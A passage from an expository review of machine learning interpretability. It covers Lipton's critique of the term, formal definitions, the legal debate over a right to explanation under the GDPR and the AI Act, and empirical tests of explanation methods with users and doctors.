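Others wanted a model that would keep working when conditions changed. The pneumonia model would have failed this test, since using it would have changed how doctors treated asthmatics. Lipton's other example was the American credit scoring company FICO, which trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the features, by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. This raises their score but not their ability to repay. The model's readability did not prevent this manipulation and may have made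 it easier.

A fourth goal was to give useful information to the person making the final decision. Lipton's analogy was a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could just name a conference, but the reasons for choosing it would be more useful to her. A diagnosis model that points to similar past cases may likewise help a doctor without showing how the model works. The last goal was fairness. Courts already used predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and a high accuracy score does little to show that such predictions do not discriminate by race.

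A method can serve one of these goals and be useless for another. The doctor who sees five similar tumours learns something about her patient, but not whether the model would treat a patient of another race differently.

### Kinds of transparency and kinds of explanation

Lipton then divided transparency, one of the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable, into three kinds. Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single best solution, even on a new dataset, but they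 had no such guarantee for deep networks.

Post hoc explanations came in four forms:

- **Text.** One group trained a model to play a game and a second model to describe the first one's strategy in words. The second model learned from explanations that human players had given, so its descriptions could sound plausible without being true of the program that was playing.
- **Visualisation.** Google engineers altered images to excite particular units of an image classifier more strongly, and dog faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the training images included so many animals.
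- **Local explanations.** LIME belongs here, as do saliency maps, which highlight the pixels whose alteration would most affect the output. Lipton warned that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.
- **Examples.** The method finds the training cases that the network represents most similarly to the new one, much as a doctor cites case studies in support of a treatment.

People have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can inspect the mechanism by which a doctor reaches a diagnosis, and the process that produces her explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. If we call human decisions interpretable, we must mean it in the post hoc sense. Lipton also saw a danger in post hoc explanations. Journalists and social scientists had shown that American colleges sometimes justified admissions decisions by citing "leadership" or "originality" when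 the real reason was racial or gender discrimination. A system that engineers tune to give people satisfying explanations could likewise learn to give misleading ones.

### Are linear models easier to interpret?

Many researchers preferred linear models to deep networks because they considered linear models interpretable. Lipton replied that this depended on the kind of interpretability. He agreed that linear models were more algorithmically transparent, but thought they could fall short on the other two kinds, simulatability and decomposability.

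Simulatability depends largely on size. A neural network with five inputs, one layer of four units and one output has 29 parameters, and a patient person could work through it with a calculator. A linear model with 10,000 features requires 10,000 multiplications. Lipton concluded that no family of models, including linear models, rule lists and decision trees, is interpretable in itself, because a model from any of them can be too large for a person to follow.

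Decomposability is less straightforward, because a weight can look meaningful and mislead. Lipton's example was the link between flu and vaccination, which can change direction when other features enter the model. Suppose that a town has 1,000 old and 1,000 young residents, with these flu rates (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu rate if vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Flu rate if unvaccinated |
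|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 21% | 200 | 25% |
| Young | 200 | 1% | 800 | 5% |

Vaccination lowers the rate by four points in both groups. But most vaccinated people are old, so 170 of the 1,000 vaccinated residents catch flu, against 90 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model that knows only who had the vaccine will learn

risk = 9% + 8% × vaccinated

and a model that also knows people's ages will learn

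risk = 5% + 20% × old − 4% × vaccinated.

Anyone can simulate either formula in their head, and each fits its data as well as a linear formula can. Yet a reader of the first would think that the vaccine causes flu. The example undermines the idea that readers can tell what a weight means just by looking at it. It doesn't favour deep networks, because one with the same single feature would make the same predictions.

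Lipton's argument for networks was about features. Suppose that a hospital wants to detect unstable heart rates from four readings taken an hour apart. One patient has a steady 80, 80, 80, 80. Two others have unstable rates of 60, 100, 60, 100 and 100, 60, 100, 60. The steady readings are the average of the two unstable sets, so any linear score for the steady patient is the average of the unstable patients' scores. No choice of weights can therefore rate both unstable patients as more at risk than the steady one. A small network can easily do this from the raw readings.

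An engineer can improve the linear model by adding features for every vital sign, such as the standard deviation of the readings, the largest jump, and the range. The model may then have hundreds of overlapping features whose weights are hard to understand, because it is unclear what it would mean for the standard deviation to rise while the range and the largest jump stay the same. Lipton cited his own work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on clinical records, in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by giving up decomposability in this way.

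However, Lipton's definition of decomposability covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs. A network that reads raw heart rates has meaningful inputs, but the numbers in its middle layers usually mean nothing to a doctor, so only its inputs meet the definition. His argument is strongest against linear models with many engineered features, but a linear model with five familiar features still has more of every kind of transparency than a deep network. Lipton claimed only that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable". He also granted that they had the better record in studying the natural world, although he knew of no theoretical reason for it.

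### Whose demand?

The following year Lipton, by then at Carnegie Mellon and Amazon, brought a shorter, angrier paper to the Long Beach symposium. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) takes its title from an imaginary researcher who has trained a network to detect cancer and insists that doctors will reject its answers without an explanation. Lipton had heard versions of this claim at many conferences, but few of the people who made it had asked doctors what they wouldn't accept or what they wanted instead.

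The meaning of "interpretable" matters because some demands for interpretability can't be met. If borrowers object that a program deciding on loans does not know what a loan is, no interpretation of a supervised model will satisfy them, because their objection is correct. Lipton also complained that researchers blamed neural networks for faults that every supervised model shares. Linear models can't distinguish causes from spurious correlations either, and they don't account for fairness.

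He was equally critical of people who dismissed the subject because human decisions are uninterpretable too. Like the enthusiasts, they had not defined "interpretable". He pointed out that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. A person can usually describe what in the world a decision depends on, even though human thought is far from simple. A linear model is simple but provides no such description of its predictions.

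Lipton thought the field's incentives kept it that way. Technical conferences published papers offering supposedly interpretable algorithms, but seldom papers examining the basis for that claim. He contrasted this with a workshop at New York University's law school, which had brought machine learning researchers together with people from medicine, journalism, policing and lending.

A small piece of later evidence supports him. *What is Interpretable?* (2018) asked doctors and machine learning experts to rate different kinds of evidence about a neural network's predictions. The doctors rated linear approximations of the network, the kind of explanation LIME gives, as the least useful. The machine learning experts had expected these to raise doctors' confidence about as much as decision trees would. The finding needs to be confirmed with more data, but it suggests that researchers had guessed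 wrong about what doctors wanted.

Medicine was researchers' favourite example of why people need interpretable models, but patients may want something different. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on the ethics of medical AI, describes a citizens' jury study in which participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

### Interpretability relative to a target

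Amit Dhurandhar and three colleagues at IBM presented *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) at the Sydney workshop. The paper defines interpretability relative to a target model, which may be a person, a linear formula, a decision tree or even something more intelligent than people. A procedure is interpretable to the target if it passes on information that improves the target's performance. This definition avoids the question of what people want.

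Formally, let M be the target model and e(M) its expected error on some chosen distribution of cases. The procedure gives the target information I, which turns it into M(I). The procedure is δ-interpretable if

e(M(I)) ≤ δ × e(M)

A δ of 1 means the information need not have helped at all, and the closer δ is to 0, the more interpretable the procedure. The target must also be able to use the information. Information that two features interact doesn't help a linear model, because the model has no term for interactions.

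Their main example came from a study that predicted people's healthcare costs. The target model was a linear model that sorted diagnoses into 32 broad groups, and its average error was 103.64% of the mean cost. A complex model with 264 finer groups reduced this to 96.52%. The study then selected 19 of the finer groups and added them to the linear model, which lowered its error to 95.83%, slightly below the complex model's. Since 95.83 / 103.64 is about 0.925, the selection procedure is 0.925-interpretable for that target model.

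In another case the target was an engineer at a semiconductor factory. Dhurandhar and colleagues gave him a list of at most four rules learned from 8,926 wafers. The list led him to a problem with gas flows, and after he fixed it, the share of wafers outside specification fell from 20% to 19%, which makes δ 0.95.

For practical use, they added a second number, γ, which measures robustness by comparing how much the target's error grows on altered or unusual test cases with and without the information. A doctor, for example, needs advice that still holds for patients who differ slightly from earlier ones.

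This definition lets researchers measure interpretability without a theory of human understanding. The evaluation scheme that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim published the same year always has a person as the final audience, even when a simpler test stands in for that person. The longer version of the IBM paper, *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), adds that a target's gain depends on both the relative complexity of the two models and the accuracy of the better model.

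The definition handles the pneumonia case badly. Suppose the target is a doctor whose error is measured on the hospital's records, in which asthmatics died less often. If an explanation reveals the asthma rule and she adopts it, her predictions fit the records better and the explanation scores well. If she recognises the rule as dangerous and ignores it, her error doesn't change and the explanation gets no credit. Dhurandhar and colleagues let the user choose the distribution of cases, so one could measure her error on asthmatics who had received no special treatment, but a hospital with such data would hardly need the explanation. Lipton argued that people want interpretations for goals that the error measure leaves out, and a definition based on error leaves out the same goals.

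When a person doesn't act on an explanation, the IBM paper proposes measuring something like satisfaction or confidence in the complex model. A misleading but plausible explanation could score very well on that measure.

### A right to explanation

Lawyers were meanwhile arguing about whether people had a legal right to explanations. Machine learning researchers learned of the debate largely through one paper from the New York workshop, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016). The paper discussed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU had adopted that April. The regulation would apply from 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater.

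Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows them, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 also entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman inferred that the law would "effectively create" a right to an explanation. They thought an explanation would at least have to show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that a loan applicant could find out whether belonging to a minority counted against them.

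One of their simulations shows how hard that could be. Every applicant, white or non-white, had a 95% chance of repaying a loan. A cautious lender approved only applicants for whom the bottom of the model's confidence interval was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the model had too little data on them to produce a narrow enough interval, so the lender turned them down. An explanation that listed only how each feature affected the predicted chance of repayment could miss that the model's uncertainty caused the rejections.

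Goodman and Flaxman assumed that linear models are easy to interpret, which Lipton disputed at the same workshop. Lipton also mentioned the new right to an explanation, but he asked how anyone would prove that an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing". He thought people could contest a decision only if the explanation made falsifiable claims.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with an article whose title stated that a right to explanation "does not exist" in the GDPR. The law's text gave them some support, because it mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, which is part of a preamble that explains the law but is not itself law. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote with Chris Russell, repeated that the GDPR contained no legally binding right. It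 proposed explanations that tell people what change, such as a higher income or one fewer missed payment, would have given them a different result, without describing the model's internal logic.

Other lawyers concluded that the binding articles did contain a right to an explanation, and some doubted that it mattered. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale called an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for" in the title of a 2017 article. The title of their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018), raised the possibility of a right to better decisions instead. Lipton complained in Long Beach that machine learning papers mentioned the law only in passing and cited only Goodman and Flaxman.

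### The 2025 ruling and the AI Act

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided the main question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

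The CJEU relied on Article 15, which lets people request the same "meaningful information about the logic involved". It reasoned that this information is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Wachter and her colleagues were correct that a recital is not law, but the court still used recital 71 to interpret the binding article. It concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

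An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its mathematical formula and the values it assigned to the woman. The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations proposed in 2017.

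So a company can't satisfy the law just by using and publishing a transparent model. A post hoc method might not satisfy it either, since LIME's formula only approximates the procedure the model applied. The court started from the purpose of contesting decisions and then worked out what an explanation must contain. Lipton had urged engineers to work in that order, and had complained in 2016 that they hardly ever discussed contestability.

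Under the ruling, a company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. Consumers still have no direct access to such information, as the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out. Scholars still disagree about the scope of the right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU's right "now has content", while *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes opinion as divided between a full right to explanation and a very limited right to be informed.

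The EU has since added a second right. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and of the main elements of that decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a bank employee who follows a program's advice. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR.

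Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how much anyone can use it yet. It depends on which systems count as high-risk, and an amending law published nine days earlier postponed the classification rules for the relevant systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Those systems include creditworthiness assessments, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For now, an applicant in the Austrian woman's position must rely on the GDPR.

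### Has anyone settled the definition?

Researchers still have no agreed definition of interpretability. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) begins its discussion of the term with a section on the "interpretability controversy" and cites Lipton's 2016 paper. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls current research ill-posed, partly because researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, and quotes a 2023 claim that there will never be a universal mathematical one. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) writes the problem as ordinary training with one extra condition, that the model be "interpretable" to some target entity, which resembles the approach of Dhurandhar and colleagues. The paper describes the formal content of that condition as an open question and then tries to answer it.

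Lipton wanted any paper that claimed interpretability to specify what it meant by the term and show that its model fits that meaning, a more modest request than asking researchers to agree on one definition. Some recent work does specify a meaning. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) treats interpretability as a set of constraints on training, and anyone can check whether a model obeys them. Examples include sparsity, which limits how many features a model may use, and monotonicity, which could mean that a driver's premium never falls as their past accidents increase.

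*Foundations of Interpretable Models* proposes a more general definition, "inference equivariance", under which a model is interpretable to a user if the two reach the same results from the same inputs. This is close to simulatability, but the user's reasoning doesn't have to follow the model's own steps. The paper acknowledges that checking this directly is intractable, since even 30 yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible inputs to check. It therefore examines which assumptions about a model's design would make the problem manageable.

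*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines the term differently, as the ability to understand a model's inner workings and how it reaches its predictions. It treats this ability as depending mainly on the model's form rather than on its particular parameter values.

These definitions can conflict. If training set all but a handful of a large network's weights to zero, a user could easily predict its outputs, so the network would be interpretable by inference equivariance. Under the physicists' definition, it would be about as hard to interpret as any other network of the same form. The IBM definition would depend instead on whether information from the network made some target more accurate. A paper that uses any of these definitions at least makes a claim that others can dispute, but two papers that both report an "interpretable"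 model may be describing unrelated properties.

Perhaps this is unavoidable. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) reads Lipton as treating interpretability as something people construct for their own purposes, and a loan applicant, a physicist and an engineer with faulty wafers have different purposes. If so, a formal definition answers only half of his complaint, because a paper must also show that its kind of interpretability serves the goal it claims to serve. Lipton saw little progress on that when he was interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), and he described interpretability as possibly among "the most confused topics in all of machine learning". He said that a paper picked at random will claim or hint that it addresses trust, fairness or causality, while the method's economic role is often "to placate a consumer".

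## How can anyone test whether an explanation is any good?

Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave a talk on this problem at the Barcelona workshop in December 2016, based on joint work with Been Kim. She compared the demand for interpretability to a demand for "good predictions". Everyone wants good predictions, but nobody can measure them without choosing a more specific measure, such as a model's average accuracy on new cases or the share of sick patients it detects. In her abstract, printed in the NIPS workshop book, she proposed that researchers do the same for interpretability by separating the objectives that the word covers and finding a suitable test for each.

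*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) came out two months later. It defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Doshi-Velez and Kim objected to the evidence researchers gave for calling a system interpretable. Some researchers built a system that proved useful and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as rule lists, to be interpretable and then searched for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these approaches were a reasonable start, since people are the right judges of what people understand. But the approaches couldn't settle whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses a few typical examples.

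### Why incomplete problems need explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought some systems could be used without explanations. Computers sort mail by postal code and warn pilots of collisions without them, either because mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that people trust the results. Like Lipton, they thought people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something that matters. They called this gap incompleteness.

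Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A model built from only a few records of pneumonia patients will make uncertain predictions, but a statistician can calculate how uncertain they are. If the records omit the extra care that kept asthmatics alive, the model will be wrong about asthmatics, and no margin of error will show it. The paper's own medical example of incompleteness is a system designed to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to their treatment.

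Other kinds of incompleteness arise outside medicine. Engineers can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A bank's loan decisions may contain a bias that nobody thought to check for. Scientists want knowledge, a goal that has no formula. Sometimes two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are each well defined, but nobody has decided how much of one to give up for the other. In each case, an explanation gives a person the chance to notice what was left out of the formal problem.

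### Three levels of evaluation

Suppose a model advises doctors on pneumonia and gives reasons for its advice. The most direct test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, is to count the mistakes doctors make when they diagnose patients with and without the reasons. A shorter version gives the doctors only part of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the model's explanations with those of a human colleague, since a doctor might learn more from the colleague. Such experiments take up experts' time and need careful design. They provide strong evidence that the explanations help with this task, but not that they would help with another.

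Human-grounded evaluation replaces the doctors with ordinary people and simplifies the task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict what the model will advise for a new patient, or work out what would have to change for the model to give different advice. This costs less, allows many more participants, and suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they are short of time. However, a participant who reads that asthma lowers the risk and correctly predicts the model's output gets full marks, even though the task gives them no reason to object to the rule.

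The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. A computer measures a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list or the depth of a decision tree. It is the cheapest option, and the paper describes it as suitable for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. But a score based on list length means little unless someone has already shown that people understand shorter lists better. Such a score also doesn't distinguish five sensible rules from a list of five that includes the asthma rule.

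Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore wanted evidence that connected the levels. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and experimental results in the cells. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. Researchers could then use statistical methods to look for the factors behind the results, much as a film website uses ratings to infer people's tastes. They suggested that likely factors include the user's available time, the user's expertise, and the number of separate pieces of information in the explanation. Filling in the table would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

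Their most practical recommendation was that evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims to help doctors should test the method with doctors or on a closely related task, while one who claims only to find shorter rule lists can count the rules. Kim repeated much of this in Sydney in the ICML tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which drew largely on the paper.

### Agreement with people

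One apparently easy test is to compare an explanation with what a person would have pointed to. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) tried something similar in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, a paper at the New York workshop. They studied networks that calculate an attention map while answering questions about pictures. The map gives each region a weight that controls how much it contributes to the answer.

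Das and colleagues tested which regions of a picture people use to answer a question about it. They showed online workers a blurred picture and a question, and let them sharpen parts of the picture by rubbing it with the mouse. About 800 workers produced maps of the regions they sharpened, covering nearly 60,000 pairs of questions and pictures. Other people who saw the partly sharpened pictures got 78.7% of the answers right, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals, so the workers had sharpened nearly everything needed to answer the questions.

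The researchers divided each map into a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the squares by weight, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| Map compared with a person's map | All pictures | After removing centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (three maps) | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
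| Model of where people look when viewing freely | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Another person's map | 0.62 | not reported |

The free-viewing model does not take the question into account, yet across all the human maps it matched people twice as well as networks built to answer questions. This was largely because people tend to ask about things in the middle of a picture, and the model nearly always highlights the middle. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not highlight the middle, the networks matched people better than the free-viewing model did, but still only very weakly.

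A low score for an explanation is hard to interpret. If a network relies on the wrong part of the picture, a faithful map will differ from people's maps, and that is when it is most useful. Das and colleagues presented their results mainly as a finding about the networks. They also pointed out that there is no single correct map, since any region that includes the cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?"

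Herman's paper at the Long Beach symposium, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), addressed the danger of rewarding agreement. It distinguished descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Even simplification counts as persuasion in this sense. Cutting a faithful decision tree from 40 levels to ten makes it easier to follow but a less accurate description of the model.

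Herman, a researcher at the University of Washington, worried that if people trusted explanations that matched their expectations, those explanations would do well in user studies. Researchers would publish them, and others would copy the methods. The field could end up producing explanations that please users without anyone intending it. In the pneumonia case, doctors expect asthma to raise the risk, so they might well prefer an explanation that left out the model's rule that asthma lowers it. They would then miss the rule they needed to know about.

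Herman suggested two remedies. One was to generate the most faithful explanation first and simplify it in a separate step, so that researchers could test each step on its own. The other was to add the user's expectations to the formula that the explanation method minimises, in a term such as

C × Σ (u(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

where u(xᵢ) is what the user expects for case i, g(xᵢ) is what the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. This term rewards agreement with the user, but it does so openly, and a researcher can see how much accuracy it costs. It also requires knowing what users expect, which Herman admitted would be expensive to find out.

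The paper reported no experiments. Herman later expressed dissatisfaction with the paper's writing and presentation in a note in the symposium's index, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. But others took up the problem. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) cited Herman's dilemma and reported an apparent consensus that good explanations overlap with human intuitions. Herman thought this assumption could lead researchers astray.

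### Faithfulness to the model

If people's approval is an unreliable guide, researchers can instead compare an explanation with the model itself. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016), presented in Barcelona, showed that this is harder than it seems, even for a linear model.

Imagine two sensors on a pregnant woman. The first picks up the baby's heartbeat mixed with the mother's, and the second picks up only the mother's. The best formula for the baby's heartbeat is

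baby = sensor 1 − sensor 2

because the subtraction removes the mother's heartbeat. The two weights are 1 and −1, so the sensors look equally important, yet the second one contains no trace of the baby. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), uses a toy example with the same arithmetic.

In general, Kindermans and colleagues assumed that the data have the form

x = a s + A n + ε

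where s is the signal that the model should recover, a shows how the signal appears in the data, n stands for distractors (such as the mother's heartbeat), A shows how those appear, and ε is random noise. A linear model with weights w recovers the signal if wᵀa = 1 and wᵀA = 0. The second condition forces the weights to cancel the distractors, so they depend on A as well as a. They describe correctly how the model calculates its output, but they may mislead anyone who reads them as showing where the signal is. Brain-imaging researchers already knew this about linear models. Kindermans and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks, where many explanations use the gradient, a measure of how much the output changes when each input changes slightly.

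They then trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and compared four explanation methods as they added more noise. One method, equivalent to multiplying the gradient by each pixel's brightness, gave very crisp pictures without noise, partly because black pixels have a brightness of zero, but the pictures got worse as the noise increased. The plain gradient was less tidy but more stable. Kindermans and colleagues had to judge these pictures by eye, and called for benchmarks in which researchers know in advance which part of the input matters.

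*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced two ways to test explanations without knowing the right answer. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's prediction, so they should change if the network changes. The first check replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network can do no better than chance on new images. For example, if a network were trained on hospital scans with shuffled diagnoses and the explanation stayed the same, it could not have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

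Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the first check their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained network. Some other methods were harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

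Guided Grad-CAM came from one of the Barcelona papers. According to the abstract on Nuit Blanche, the paper evaluated its explanations partly by whether they inspired people's trust. That isn't enough, because the sanity checks show that a map can look convincing and have little to do with the model.

Passing the checks shows only that an explanation depends on the model, not that it is right. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the first check depend on the task. It used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this modified check, so this evidence gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

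Researchers now apply the same idea to large language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a language model's internal activity into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. A second language model reads passages that activate a unit and describes what the unit responds to. The description scores highly if a language model can use it to predict where the unit will be active.

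Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. When they fed a trained model random noise instead of consistent representations of words, the scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring did measure something.

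The descriptions of the random models may be true. Units in those models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which makes them easy to describe. In the later layers of a trained model, units were less tied to single words, but the average score doesn't capture this. A good score therefore shows that a description predicts when a unit is active, but not that the unit reflects anything the model learned.

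### Experiments with ordinary users

None of these checks can establish whether an explanation helps anybody. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) investigated this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Hanna Wallach, a co-author, spoke at the New York workshop and sat on the Long Beach panel. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Each saw a model with two or eight features, either with its weights visible or as a black box. The models' predictions were the same in every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

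People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Following its predictions would have made their own estimates more accurate, but they followed them no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes.

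The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartments. Participants corrected the mistakes better when they gave their own estimate before seeing the model. The disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared when the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual.

This is an important result for human-grounded evaluation. Participants were best at predicting the output of the small transparent model, and predicting output is one of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended. But they were worse at catching that model's errors than a black box's, and catching errors is often why people want transparency. The participants were not property experts, though, and experts might have noticed the odd apartments without help.

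Researchers seldom test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned something like a user study in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included a test of their explanations on people. That figure is probably too low, because the search missed studies that the abstract did not describe in the expected words. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which included tests with users.

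The tests were also poor. Some papers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues did not count a comparison with human annotations as a test if nobody had used the explanations, so they would not have counted the study by Das and colleagues either.

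Recent experiments have mostly found that explanations bring small benefits or none. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions with 37.0% accuracy on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. Participants would have done much better by always accepting the AI's answer, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time.

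*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result from November. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which would take someone who is normally right 60% of the time to about 63.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from no effect to a 33% increase in the odds. There was also no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the AI depended on whether the AI was right.

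### Experiments with doctors

Experiments with doctors give some idea of how explanations affect them, but the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

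Two studies of skin cancer diagnosis differed on whether explanations make doctors more accurate. In the 2024 study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised doctors' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. Its 2025 successor, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

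The largest reported benefit comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, while others received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list produced no significant improvement over working alone.

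Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. They noted that this comparison left out the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

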